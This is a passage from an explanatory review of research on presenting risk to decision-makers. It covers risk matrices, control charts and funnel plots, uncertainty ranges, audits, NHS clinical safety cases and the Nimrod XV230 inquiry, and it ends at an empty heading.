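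Most people could read off the basic facts, and every group averaged between 6 and 7 correct answers out of 8. They also answered 18 harder questions, such as which of two council schemes had cut the likelihood of a flood the most. The average score was 7.2 with either text or square cells, 7.6 with the ordinary matrix and 7.75 with the growing cells. Only the score with growing cells was higher than the score with text by more than chance could easily explain, and the gain was about half a question. The ordinary matrix had no clear advantage over text. It might help when a reader has thirty risks to compare, but these readers had only one or two at a time.

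The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, also varied the labels. Some people saw each scale numbered 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125, 625. The explanation of the bands was either in a separate key or built into the display. These are the average scores out of 18:

| Labels | Key | Ordinary matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Separate | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
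| 1 to 5 | Built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | Separate | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | Built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

The new labels raised the overall average from 7.6 to 10.4, a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations. Everyone had already read that each step meant a fivefold increase, so the labels mainly kept that fact in view. They also made some questions very easy, because readers could almost read off the axis how many times more likely A was than B. When Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out, most of the effect remained.

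The labels also helped readers of plain text. When the key was separate, text readers with the new labels scored slightly higher than matrix readers with the same labels, so most of the improvement came from the numbers and little from the matrix. However, people made slightly more mistakes with the new labels when reading off a single value.

The 2020 National Risk Register adopted the growing cells, according to *Which risk should I fix?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from the Cambridge research centre behind the experiments. The evidence for that change is weaker than the evidence for the labels, because neither experiment found a significant difference between growing and ordinary cells.

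Fewer than three in ten participants had used a risk matrix before, and those with experience did comparatively well with the ordinary version, so a professional who has read the same grid for years may gain less from a new one. The label "625" makes sense only if the top band is 625 times the bottom one, but the register has probabilities only for its likelihood bands, and its impact bands are merely in rank order. Sutherland and colleagues acknowledge that such numbers can make a rough judgement look precise, though they consider vague words the greater danger. Even with the best design, participants got about seven of the 18 comparisons wrong.

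### Colour boundaries

None of those matrices had coloured cells, though most real ones do. Suppose amber covers probabilities from 5% to 25% and green covers anything lower. A council faces two possible floods, each of which would do £1 million of damage, and it can afford a scheme to reduce the probability of only one. The first scheme cuts one flood's probability from 20% to 10%, which prevents an expected loss of £100,000 but leaves the risk amber. The second cuts the other's from 6% to 4%, which prevents an expected loss of only £20,000 but turns the risk green, so the council has one fewer amber risk to report.

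*Do colored cells in risk matrices affect decision-making and risk perception?* (Proto, Recchia and colleagues, 2023) reports two randomised studies that looked for this bias. Participants chose between risk reductions and said how much they would pay for them. The hypothesis drew on fuzzy-trace theory, according to which people decide largely from the gist of information ("it's amber") even when they have the exact figures. Participants tended to favour reductions that crossed a colour boundary, even when another option was better. The effect was stronger among people who were good with numbers, and may have been absent in everyone else.

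Proto and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the effect did not appear consistently when they compared reductions at different levels of impact. They cautiously suggest leaving colour out of a matrix meant to inform, and keeping it when the aim is to persuade people to act at a set level of risk. Sutherland and Protopopescu's leaflet, written while the paper was still under review, gives the finding and the advice without these doubts, a small example of how a summary can omit the uncertainty in a full report.

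The link with numeracy is also unsettled. *Examining the Impact of a Novel Blood Glucose Monitor* describes an exercise in which 103 people with diabetes saw blood sugar readings with and without colour. Colour prompted more of the less numerate patients to act on a high reading (18 of 31, against 13 of 31 without it) but made no difference to the most numerate. The gap is only five people, and the task was different. These patients had to notice that a single reading was high, whereas Proto's participants had to compare two improvements. Colour may help people notice a high reading but make it harder for them to compare improvements.

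### How a control chart works

Many dashboards compare this month's figure with last month's. In the restart example, the tile for overdue maintenance was amber and worse than the month before, and the manager would want to know whether anything at the plant had changed. A control chart helps to answer that by graphing a measure over time, with limits that separate ordinary random variation from a real change. *Shewharts Forgotten Lessons* (Mohammed, Cheng and colleagues, 2001) credits the chart to Walter Shewhart, a physicist and engineer at Bell Laboratories in the 1920s.

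Suppose the plant has 400 maintenance jobs due each month and finishes 20% of them late on average, so the chart's centre line is at 20%. If each job runs late independently of the others, the standard deviation of the monthly figure is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 percentage points. Shewhart set the limits at three standard deviations from the mean, so here they are 14% and 26%.

Months at 18%, 23% and 21% are then ordinary variation. Investigating the 23% month will probably turn up nothing, and to improve the figures, managers need to change how the plant schedules all its maintenance. A month at 27% probably has a specific cause, such as a broken crane, and somebody should look for it.

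A dashboard tile that turns amber at 22% would do so in about one month in six even if nothing had changed. The upper control limit would give a false alarm about once in 60 years, but it is slower to detect a real change. If the late rate rises to 24% and stays there, each month has about a 17% chance of crossing the limit, so the first alarm takes nearly six months on average. Limits at two standard deviations would catch the rise in about two months, with a false alarm every four years or so. Many users keep the wide limits and add rules about patterns, such as investigating after six months in a row on the same side of the centre line.

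Mohammed and colleagues describe two mistakes: treating ordinary variation as a special event, and treating a special event as ordinary variation. No choice of limits can eliminate both. They argue that the usual methods in the British health service, including league tables that rank hospitals from best to worst, gave managers little guidance on when to act. Some hospital is always at the bottom of a league table, even when all the hospitals are equally good.

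To compare hospitals of different sizes, analysts use a control chart called a funnel plot, whose limits narrow as the number of patients grows. If 20% of patients wait too long on average, the limits are 8% and 32% for a hospital with 100 patients, and 17% and 23% for one with 1,600. If the figure is 26% at both hospitals, a league table would rank them equally, but the funnel plot shows that only the larger hospital is outside its limits.

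Mohammed and colleagues' best-known case is the Bristol Royal Infirmary, where too many babies died after heart surgery. They write that control charts could have given a basis for action in 1987, eleven years before outside bodies acted. But in their own charts, Bristol's death rate was within the limits in 1984–87 and 1988–90, and crossed the upper limit only in the data for 1991–95. This supports a weaker claim, that a chart might have brought action forward by a few years if someone had drawn one and acted on it.

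### League tables against control charts

Three members of that team, Marshall, Mohammed and Rouse, tested the idea in *A randomised controlled trial of league tables and control charts* (2004). They gave health-service board members either three league tables or three funnel plots of death rates within 30 days, and asked them whether they would take action and against which providers. According to *The Use of Control Charts by Laypeople and Hospital Decision-Makers* (Schmidtke, Watson and Vlaev, 2017), readers of the league tables wanted an average of 0.9, 4.5 and 1.6 investigations for the three sets of data, while readers of the funnel plots wanted 0.5, 1.0 and 0.2, about a quarter as many in total.

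Fewer investigations are an improvement only if the ones avoided would have found nothing. *A randomized comparison between league tables and funnel plots* (Anell, Hagberg and colleagues, 2017) tested this with 221 decision-makers in Swedish healthcare. Each saw four measures of cancer care for 12 to 16 hospitals and chose, for each hospital, whether to do nothing, ask for more information or intervene. League-table readers suggested action in 44% of cases and funnel-plot readers in 21%. Funnel-plot readers made more appropriate decisions on average, but they more often failed to react when they should have.

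Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a needless action does compared with a missed problem. Suppose 10 hospitals in 100 have a real problem. League-table readers act on 44 hospitals and catch 9 of the problems, while funnel-plot readers act on 21 and catch 7. The league table then leads to 23 extra actions and finds two extra problems. Those extra actions are a small burden if each is a phone call, but probably not if each is a ward closure. A display that suits a board trying to avoid pointless inquiries may therefore be the wrong one for an inspector looking for another failure like Bristol's.

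To find where readers go wrong, Schmidtke and colleagues showed 170 university students, and then 47 senior staff at one NHS hospital trust, a year of figures for patients who waited more than four hours in an emergency department. Some saw a line graph with control limits, and others saw the same graph without them. Everyone had to say whether any month was outside the range expected by chance, and whether they would investigate the latest change. The hospital staff also had to say which decision the chart supported. The figures below are the shares who gave the statistically correct answer.

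| Question | Students, with limits | Students, without | Hospital staff, with limits | Hospital staff, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is any month outside the limits of chance? | 64% | 13% | 63% | 4% |
| Does the chart suggest an investigation? | Not asked | Not asked | 79% | 9% |
| Would you investigate? | 56% | 48% | 68% | 39% |

The difference in the first row partly reflects extra information, because the people without limits had to estimate by eye what the others could see. In the last row, the limits made no significant difference to the students' choices, even though they helped many more students spot an unusual month. The hospital staff did change their choices. Only 16% of the students had heard of control charts, compared with 60% of the staff, so the staff may have known better what to do with an unusual point. Experience of investigations and what they cost could also explain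 why the staff responded differently.

The staff results come from only 24 people who saw the limits and 23 who didn't, and a choice counted as correct if it followed the chart's rule. About three in ten of the staff who saw the limits said they would do the opposite of what the rule recommended. Some of them may have been wrong, but a manager who investigates a month inside the limits because a nurse has reported a broken scanner is using information that isn't in the chart.

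### Stated uncertainty, trust and delay

Control limits are one way to show uncertainty. Another is to put a range beside a number. Writers often hesitate to give a range because they expect readers to lose trust or put off deciding.

*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. The experiments varied the topic (such as global warming or immigration), the amount of uncertainty, and whether it was expressed in words or numbers. Readers noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was in words. The Nuffield Foundation's *Uncertainty about facts can be reported without damaging public trust in news* reports that the best results came from calling the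 figure an estimate and giving its numerical range. For the welds at the plant, that would mean writing "an estimated 5 in 1,000 have a serious crack (range 2 to 20)".

The participants read about public facts, and a manager reading about a pressure vessel might react differently. A small loss of trust in the number may also be desirable. If the crack rate could be anything from 2 to 20 in 1,000, a reader who trusts the figure of 5 completely has misunderstood it. It would be more damaging if readers trusted the engineers less for admitting the range, but van der Bles and colleagues found little loss of trust in the source either.

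Describing probabilities in words is riskier because readers supply their own numbers. Sutherland and colleagues mention intelligence analysts who took "serious possibility" to mean anything from a 20% to an 80% chance. In the earlier warning example, where a shutdown cost 60 and a bad state cost 200, shutting down was the better choice if the probability of the bad state was above 30%. Two managers who read "serious possibility" as 20% and 80% would therefore make opposite decisions, each believing the document supported them.

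There is more evidence for the worry about delay. The Swedish decision-makers with funnel plots acted half as often as the others, and some of the action they didn't take was needed. But a range does not always make people passive. In experiments on wildfire warnings, people who read that their house had a 30–40% chance of being in the burn zone chose to evacuate more often than people who saw the risk on a map. Because the comparison was with a map, the experiments don't show how people would have responded to a single figure. The maps were also flawed. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (2025) follows up an earlier finding that people underestimate the danger when a map uses transparency to show levels of risk, and reports evidence that darker areas look more dangerous.

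Delay can also be the right response to uncertainty. In the restart example, waiting for the X-ray film cost £60,000 and a cracked weld would do £10 million of damage. If the manager sees only the typical figure of 5 cracked welds in 1,000, the expected loss from restarting is £50,000, so restarting looks cheaper. If the manager also sees the range, and considers 2 in 1,000 and 20 in 1,000 equally likely, the average is 11 in 1,000. The expected loss is then £110,000, and waiting is cheaper. An experiment that counted only how often managers went ahead would record the range as a cause of inaction, although it led to the better decision. A good experiment therefore needs a task in which the researchers know which choice is best, and needs to count wrong delays separately from right ones.

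### From the survey to the control room

These experiments tested numbers and displays, not safety cases, so they provide no evidence on whether drawing an argument as a diagram helps a reviewer find flaws in it. Their participants also had little at stake. Sutherland and colleagues paid £1.40 or £2.20 for a questionnaire that took about 23 minutes, Schmidtke and colleagues offered a chance to win a shopping voucher, and the wildfire experiments paid 5 cents for a correct decision. A manager with £6,000 an hour at stake might read a chart more carefully than these participants did, or might look for a reason to ignore it.

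Trials in working hospitals measure what happens to patients, which matters far more than a quiz score. Schmidtke and colleagues describe one from 2008 in which some wards received control charts of their own infections. Infections fell further in those wards than in the others, but the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because staff in the two groups talked to each other. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* cites a later randomised trial that linked control charts to fewer adverse outcomes after surgery. These trials cannot separate the effect of seeing the chart from the effect of everything staff did after receiving it.

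The survey participants also answered alone and mostly without time pressure, whereas a board reads its dashboard together, often with forty minutes for the whole agenda. A member who understands control limits could correct the others, but a chief executive who has already promised the customer a delivery could just as easily persuade members who understand the chart to disregard it.

The largest omission from these experiments may be the person who makes the display. The researchers choose the scale and calculate the limits, and they have no stake in whether flood A looks worse than flood B. At the plant, the maintenance department might draw the chart that the board uses to judge it. Suppose the share of late jobs averages 20% for six months and 24% for the next six. With limits calculated from the first six months, a month at 27% is above the upper limit of 26%. If the department recalculates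 from all twelve months, the mean becomes 22% and the upper limit rises to about 28%, so the month at 27% no longer stands out, though every number on the chart is accurate.

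## Studies of real documents and the people who use them

People who write a document usually have a stake in how it reads, as the maintenance department does in its own chart. Researchers have therefore studied real documents, and some have also interviewed the people who wrote or received them. Most of this evidence concerns whether the documents mention a danger at all. One large hospital study also covers how the decision-makers responded.

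### Fallacies in safety arguments

A fallacy is a step of reasoning that looks sound but doesn't support its conclusion. In *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, Greenwell, Knight and colleagues (2006) looked for fallacies in three real safety arguments. They combined what they found with general lists of fallacies to make a guide for engineers who have no training in logic. The guide covers errors such as circular reasoning and the omission of key evidence.

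The safety case for the restart would be circular if it argued that the pressure stays below 20 bar because the trip is reliable, and that the trip is reliable because the pressure has always stayed below 20 bar. The pressure may never have risen high enough to need the trip. The case would omit key evidence if it cited the pressure test but did not mention the missing film. A careful reader can spot the circular argument from the text alone, but only somebody who knows about the welding is likely to notice the omission.

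Three arguments are enough to show that professional work can contain fallacies, but far too few to estimate how often it does. A fallacy also doesn't prove that the system is dangerous, because the trip may work perfectly and the engineers may only need a better argument for it.

### Charts in hospital board papers

Judging whether a chart has control limits is much easier than judging whether an argument is sound, so researchers can check hundreds of charts. For *Considering chance in quality and safety performance measures* (2017), Schmidtke, Poots and colleagues randomly picked 30 of England's 163 acute hospital trusts (the NHS bodies that run hospitals) and took one set of board papers from each. The median set was 148 pages long and had about 40 charts. The researchers examined the 589 charts that concerned quality or safety, out of 1,488 in total, for any indication of the role of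 chance.

Only 88 of the 589 charts (15%) had control limits or error bars, with 72 showing control limits and 16 showing error bars. The paper's abstract gives the share as 6% because it divides by all 1,488 charts, including those on finance and staffing that the researchers had not examined for this purpose. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* also wrongly reports that 14 of the 30 sets had no control chart. In the original count, 14 sets had at least one and 16 had none. Specialists in presenting data made both mistakes, so hospital staff who condense thousands of figures for a board probably make some too.

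Many charts had a target line but no control limits. A target line shows whether the hospital met a requirement, but not whether its performance has changed. One trust's graph of readmissions peaked in December, which might well have prompted a board member to ask for an investigation. When the researchers redrew the graph with control limits at three standard deviations, the peak was inside them. They could not redraw any comparisons between wards or hospitals as funnel plots because the papers did not give patient numbers.

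Even among the 72 control charts, only six stated where the limits were. Narrow limits cause many more false alarms than wide ones, so a board member who saw a point just outside an unlabelled line couldn't tell how seriously to take it.

Boards in England and Australia relied heavily on the traffic-light rating, a status reported only as red, amber or green. Riley (2021), of NHS England, describes it as still the most common tool NHS boards used to understand performance. *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality* compared eight Australian public hospitals. Five had a summary table of indicators for the board, and all five tables used traffic-light colours to compare results with a target. Many interviewees complained that unrealistic targets set off red or orange flags. One, whose hospital had few staff to spare for investigations, described a drop in performance that alarmed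 the board but was only ordinary variation.

Boards know more than their papers show. Many have a quality and safety committee that may see more detail, and members can ask questions. But some evidence suggests that board members lack a clear picture. Duckett, in *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?*, cites a 2012 survey in the Australian state of Victoria in which virtually all respondents thought care at their own hospital was at least as good as at a typical one. That could be true only if there were hardly any below-average hospitals, or if the boards of the worse ones had not replied. Duckett proposed about 70 more indicators, with control charts for the key trends. These could help a board compare its hospital with others, but they would also lengthen board papers, which were already long, at least in England.

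### Did training change the charts?

NHS England responded to the English findings with a programme called Making Data Count, which gave board members an hour and a half of training and data analysts three hours. By 2021 control charts had become more common, although 75 of 217 hospital trusts still had none in their board papers. In an early comparison, trusts that had taken the training used nine times as many control charts as similar trusts that had not. But trusts chose whether to take the training, and the keen ones might have changed their charts anyway.

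Schmidtke, Kudrna and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster randomised evaluation of a training intervention*, removed that problem by assigning the training at random. Programme staff invited 75 trusts that were not using control charts. Sixteen agreed to take part and one later dropped out. Half were assigned to get the training at once and half to wait. About five months after the training, the share of quality and safety charts that were control charts had risen by 29 percentage points in the trained trusts and by 30 points in the trusts still waiting.

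The training may have made no difference, but the trial was too small to establish that. Adjusted for each trust's starting point, the estimated effect was a gain of 9 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 34 to a gain of 52. The trusts on the waiting list could also have learned from the programme's talks at national events and its free online materials. Of the 33 trainees who gave feedback, 32 said they intended to change what they did. Without the waiting trusts for comparison, this feedback and the 29-point rise would have looked like good evidence that the training worked.

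The trial also counted small summary icons as control charts. Each icon shows whether a measure is getting better, getting worse or varying only by chance, and analysts derive it from a full chart that the board may not see. A page with one full chart and eight icons therefore counted as nine charts. Icons keep the board's paper short and, unlike ordinary traffic-light ratings, distinguish real change from chance variation. Neither evaluation measured whether boards with more control charts made different decisions.

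### What audits ask people to fix

Auditors usually end with a list of corrective actions that the organisation must take. *Audit masquerade* (2024), by Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae, examines 327 of these actions. Ben Hutchinson discussed the results on The Safety of Work, a podcast about safety research. The podcast's notes describe a weak connection between audits and physical improvements in safety. Hutchinson said some audits were "very poorly calibrated" to finding out about daily work and its risks.

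At the chemical plant, the auditors found that supervisors had signed off three restarts before the last test result came in. The plant could close the finding either by rewriting the sign-off procedure and having every supervisor sign a copy, or by fitting a lock on the feed valve that opens only when the laboratory enters a passing result. The new procedure is cheap, and an auditor can confirm it without visiting the plant. But a supervisor in a hurry can ignore it, whereas the lock would have stopped all three early restarts.

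Some paperwork is worth correcting. Correcting the fire brigade's telephone number in an emergency plan, for example, could save lives. A count of administrative actions therefore doesn't by itself measure how much of an audit was wasted. It also leaves out the dangers that the auditors never found, which are the main concern when people say that audits can "fail silently". An audit that misses a danger produces the same clean report as one where there was no danger to find. Asked on the podcast whether audits improve the safety of work, Hutchinson answered, "Possibly, but it depends."

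### Thirteen safety cases in the NHS

The fullest study of how people write and use safety cases was done in hospitals. Elisa Liberati and colleagues at THIS Institute followed what they describe as the first documented attempt to write safety cases for clinical pathways, the routes that patients take through care. It was part of Safer Clinical Systems, a programme developed at Warwick University and funded by the Health Foundation. Eight NHS hospital sites took part from 2011 to 2014. Five of them continued until 2016, joined by a ninth site.

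At each site, a team of clinicians chose a pathway, such as prescribing in an acute medical unit or the handover from daytime to out-of-hours staff. They mapped it, searched it for hazards with methods borrowed from other industries, introduced controls and wrote up the result as a safety case. This was supposed to include a claim about how safe the pathway now was and an argument to support it. It was written for the hospital's own executives and board. No regulator was involved, and the pathways stayed open whatever the documents contained.

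The researchers did 143 interviews and over 850 hours of observation, and analysed 13 safety cases. There should have been 14, but one site struggled with the programme and never produced its safety case. Only 15 of the interviews were with executives or board members, so the evidence about what clinicians did is much stronger than the evidence about why leaders did or didn't act.

#### What the teams found

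The search for hazards worked well. Among the 11 safety cases that gave a number, the median was 22 hazards (range 5 to 99). People who worked on the pathway every day had not known about some of them. One participant described spending years in a hospital before learning, through conversations for the project, that colleagues did things nobody had realised. Much of this benefit came from the mapping and the conversations, before anybody had written the safety case.

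The teams could deal with some of the hazards themselves, such as muddled communication or a task that no one clearly owned. Teams at every site also found problems far beyond their control, including too few staff. Some described these in the safety case, hoping senior managers would act, while others left them out. An observer at one meeting noted that staff didn't bother to write down changes they knew to be impossible.

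That is a failure at the second of the four steps between a danger and a decision, where somebody has found the danger but it doesn't get into the document. This can happen without anyone at the meeting being dishonest. *Culture follows structure*, from HSSIB, England's health safety investigation body, describes silence among staff as a rational response when the conditions for speaking up are missing. A board may not realise that its staff have already removed the unmanageable problems from the list it receives.

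#### Why none could make a clear safety claim

The 13 documents were generally better at describing hazards than at showing that the pathway was safe. None made an unambiguous safety claim with a strong argument behind it, and none explicitly discussed whether the risks were as low as reasonably practicable.

The simplest explanation is that some pathways weren't safe enough for the claim to be true. One safety case reported 99 ways the pathway could fail, reliability that was still below an acceptable level, and a need for radical redesign. It failed as a safety case, which is meant to show that a pathway is acceptably safe, but it was far more useful to a decision-maker than a vague assurance. The number 99 means little by itself, however, because a team that divides hazards finely will count more of them than one that groups them.

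The teams also lacked expertise. Engineers in other industries train for years to do this work, but these clinicians had a few training sessions, a manual and a telephone helpline. Some didn't understand how their evidence was supposed to support a claim, so they listed what they had done in the project instead of explaining how safe the pathway had become. One participant valued the document as a store of everything the team had done, but doubted that anyone used it to prove the pathway safe.

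It was also hard to decide where a pathway ended. A patient's route might involve dozens of machines, computer systems and meetings, and assessing how they combined was much harder than assessing each one separately. Some teams made a separate claim for each hazard, comparing the risk before and after their changes. Such claims don't show the combined risk. For example, 22 independent hazards that each harm 1 patient in 1,000 would together harm about 1 in 46.

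Some sites did claim improvements, but these did not always hold up when the researchers checked the statistics.

### Why the boards did or didn't act

Some leaders welcomed the safety cases. One said a safety case would be easier to respond to than the usual quality data, and that an unsafe part of the system would always become a priority. One team told its board directly that its processes were unsafe. A team member saw this as the main strength of the exercise because it alerted people to the problem.

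Other leaders doubted whether they should or could act. Better staffing, prompt discharge of patients and computer systems that exchange data all depend partly on organisations outside the hospital. A board can understand a safety case and still be unable to make the changes it recommends, in which case the document has gone to the wrong decision-maker.

Money was also short, and boards tended to spend it on harm that had already happened. One leader compared this to a council that waits for a death before it pays for a pedestrian crossing. The preference is easier to defend than the comparison suggests. Suppose a hospital can afford to remove only one of two hazards. The first injured a patient last year. The second has never injured anyone, but a clinical team estimates a 25% chance each year that it will. The board knows that the first injury happened, while the 25% comes from people who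 may be hoping to win money for their own ward. But the second hazard's clean record is weak evidence of safety, because a few years without an injury would be unsurprising even at that rate. A board that always chooses hazards that have already caused injury will pay to remove the others only after they hurt somebody.

Leaders also worried about the number of documents. A hospital has hundreds of connected pathways, and one leader said that if each had a safety case, nobody would ever read them. The median document in the study was 43 pages long, including its summary and appendices, so 200 pathways would need 8,600 pages. Writing only a few safety cases also has a drawback, because the pathways that have one get more attention whether or not they are the most dangerous. A leader feared that money would go to the part of the hospital that complained most effectively while worse harm continued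 elsewhere.

A board also has reasons to prefer not to receive a document that lists many hazards. It has a legal duty to act on the safety risks it learns about, and some leaders worried about how the press would report such a document. The safety cases varied in how openly they described residual risk, but the study doesn't establish that fear of publicity was the cause.

Other leaders couldn't see what a safety case added to their existing risk register. The Health Foundation had expected safety cases to add depth, because they draw on risk assessments, incident reports and local experience, while a dashboard condenses data. The 13 documents had that depth, but a board couldn't use them to compare hazards on different pathways, which it needs to do when it can't afford to fix them all. The researchers recommended a framework for setting priorities, and warned that risk matrices might be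 too flawed to provide it.

They also acknowledged that leaders might have responded differently under a regulator with the power to close a service. Such a regulator could make a board take the 99 failures seriously, but could equally lead the next team to report fewer of them.

### Sujan and Habli's reply

Sujan and Habli responded to the study in an editorial, *Changing the patient safety mindset* (2024). They argue that safety cases would be a valuable addition to Safer Clinical Systems and to patient safety more widely. The NHS in England already has some experience with them. Manufacturers of health software have had to submit safety cases since 2013, though these have focused narrowly on technology and received limited support from the organisations involved.

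The disagreement with the NHS study is smaller than it first appears. Sujan and colleagues argued in 2016 that healthcare should use safety cases to set out its risks, not as a regulatory tool to demonstrate that those risks are acceptable. The 13 documents fit that view, since they were generally better at setting out risks than at showing they were acceptable. The study gives hospitals reason to try the method if they want to know what could go wrong on a pathway, but it gives much less support to regulators who want proof that the pathway is safe.

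Both writers disclosed in the editorial that they had worked on the Safer Clinical Systems programme, so they had an interest in its success. The Health Foundation funded both the programme and its evaluation, but the researchers still reported the programme's failures.

The teams found preparing a safety case slow and difficult, and the researchers think wider use would require new specialist staff. If most of the benefit comes from mapping the pathway and talking to colleagues, a hospital might get it with less work by doing those two things and writing a five-page list of hazards. Nobody in the programme tested that alternative.

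### Practitioners in other industries

Experts report difficulties similar to the hospitals' in industries that have used safety cases for decades, though inexperience could still explain some of the hospitals' problems. For the 2016 paper, Sujan and colleagues drew on literature reviews covering six British industries: cars, aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. Specialists wrote the reviews in early 2011, checked each other's work and discussed the findings at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare. The results reflect what the experts had read and seen, and may omit unpublished practices.

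They found that the move from fixed rules to broad safety goals had at times confused both companies and regulators. Inexperienced people could produce safety cases that were too complex, had no clear focus and existed mainly to satisfy the regulator. In the car industry, many safety cases concentrated on the process engineers had followed, and in extreme cases they became very bulky. The NHS teams had similarly listed their activities, although they had no regulator to satisfy. People may describe their work instead because it is much easier to document than safety.

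For *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) invited 45 people and interviewed nine specialists about their experience, including two software developers, two assessors from a US federal agency and two university researchers. Seven said that the clear structure of a safety case helped developers and assessors communicate. One assessor explained that it made problems easier to pinpoint, so a manufacturer could understand what the regulator wanted.

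Three said that writing the case made them think more rigorously. A safety analyst described coming across an assumption and realising that somebody needed to check whether any evidence supported it. The NHS teams also learned a lot while preparing their documents. In both studies, the writers benefited from preparing the documents, whether or not a decision-maker read them.

The specialists reported most difficulty finding their way around large safety cases, especially those drawn as diagrams. They found small diagrams easy to follow, and five of the nine advised combining diagrams with text and tables. The next biggest difficulty was keeping the document up to date, because a change in the software can undermine an argument that nobody has reviewed since. The safety case for the restart was out of date in a similar way, because its writers finished it before anyone knew about the corrosion.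 The specialists also worried that manufacturers who write their own safety cases could overlook or leave out inconvenient facts.

Cheng and colleagues asked participants to rate each benefit and difficulty from 1 to 5. Communication and rigorous thinking both averaged 3.86, and help with new systems that have no regulations yet averaged 3.71. Those averages are possible only if seven people answered, so the ranking is unreliable because one person choosing a score one point lower would account for the gap. People who accept an invitation to talk about safety cases may also like them more than those who decline. The interviews are more useful as a list of problems to look for.

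### Two accounts of false assurance

*Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (Rae and Alexander, 2017) describes safety work that gives people more confidence than it justifies. "Probative" means able to prove something. An activity is probatively blind to a danger if it would produce much the same reassuring result whether or not the danger was there.

Suppose 10% of plants have a serious hidden fault. An auditor checks whether training records are complete, and 95% of sound plants pass, as do 90% of faulty ones. After a pass, the chance of a fault is 9.5%, barely lower than before. If the auditor instead used a physical test that 95% of sound plants and only 20% of faulty ones pass, a pass would lower the chance to 2.3%. A summary page might show either result as a green tick. To judge how much the tick lowers the chance of a fault, a manager needs to know how often faulty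 plants pass the check.

Audits that look mainly at records fit this account if the records have little to do with the danger. Graphs without control limits fit it at least partly, because a board can study them every month and still be unable to tell a real decline from chance. The Victorian survey also fits, because nearly all the respondents were confident, though some of them must have been wrong. The NHS safety cases are evidence that safety work doesn't have to be like this, because the teams searched in a way that could turn up bad news and found some.

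In *Writing plans instead of eliminating risks*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2022) examine what documents allow people to do. They call a document an "enabling device" if it lets work begin that a rule or contract would otherwise hold back. This can be sensible. For example, a permit that a supervisor signs after testing the air in a tank may prevent a death. An enabling device becomes a problem when it still allows work to begin but no longer has much connection with the risk.

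They describe four ways this can happen, and the restart provides an example of each. Suppose the plant has a form that requires a plan for inspecting the welds, and the manager writes "film due at 8 a.m." and ticks the box.

1. **The document becomes more speculative than functional.** It describes an inspection that hasn't happened yet.
2. **Assumptions look more real once they are written down.** "The weld is probably fine" was a guess in the workshop, but on a signed form it looks like a finding.
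3. **Writing feels like solving.** The manager has dealt with the form and no longer feels the same need to deal with the weld.
4. **The document becomes the thing that people manage.** Head office tracks how many forms are complete, and not how many welds are sound.

The film can reveal a crack and everyone knows it is missing, so this manager is not probatively blind. The form allows the restart to go ahead without the film. This plant therefore needs a rule that nobody may restart the unit until the result is in, whereas a better test would help a plant whose checks can't detect the danger.

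The 2022 paper is theoretical and has no data of its own. Audits provide some support for the fourth mechanism if organisations close findings by correcting documents and leave the hazard unchanged. Safety cases written mainly for a regulator also fit the mechanism, since a licence may depend on them. The NHS study can't test it, because no pathway's opening depended on its safety case. That may help explain why one team felt able to report 99 ways to fail. If reporting them would have closed its ward, the team would have had a strong reason to report fewer.

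### What happened to patients and workers

None of these studies properly tested either account. A proper test would follow a set of documents from when somebody uses them to start work, inspect the real hazards at the same time, and then count the accidents. The board-paper survey covered one meeting at each trust, and the interviews relied on people describing their own behaviour. Serious accidents are also rare, so a study of nine hospitals or nine engineers could hardly detect a change in how often they happen. The NHS researchers had over 850 hours of observation but could not properly assess whether the safety cases had made patients safer, partly because the data on care and its results were poor.

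*The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety* summarises a 2009 survey of 490 American hospitals. Jiang and colleagues asked chief executives and hospital presidents what their boards did, and compared the answers with measures of care and with death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were. Hospitals whose boards used a dashboard with national comparisons did better on both, with death scores below 6.5, against more than 7 in hospitals without one. The survey found no significant difference between hospitals that reported corrective actions to the board after patients came to harm and those that did not.

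A board that sees how its hospital compares with others may well ask better questions. But the hospitals with dashboards could also have had more money, or more capable managers who would have improved care anyway. The same survey found better results where boards had a quality committee, set goals for improvement and tied executives' performance reviews to safety. A hospital that does one of these things probably does several, so the survey can't show which of them, if any, reduced deaths.

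## Accident inquiries: safety cases and technical briefings

An accident inquiry can often show what one board did with one document and why, which a survey of 490 hospitals can't. Investigators collect the reports, emails and minutes and question the people who wrote and read them. However, they study only cases that ended badly, and they already know the outcome. The inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006 examined a complete safety case. The inquiries into the losses of the space shuttles Columbia (2003) and Challenger (1986) examined short technical briefings that engineers gave while a decision was still open.

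### The fire on Nimrod XV230

XV230 was a reconnaissance aircraft that entered service in 1969. On 2 September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out why, and he published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

Fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and collected in a bay beside a fuel tank, according to the review's executive summary, which a training company reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. A hot-air duct in the same bay ignited the fuel. A leaking fuel coupling was the next most likely source of the fuel. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) put the pipes' temperature at 400 degrees. The bay had no automatic fire suppression,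 and the crew could not reach it.

The danger had built up in stages. The manufacturer fitted the duct in about 1969, extended the hot-air system in about 1979, and installed permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. In November 2004 a hot-air duct burst on another Nimrod, which Haddon-Cave thought should have been a "wake up call". The people responsible for the fleet were then close to finishing its safety case.

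### How the safety case got its signatures

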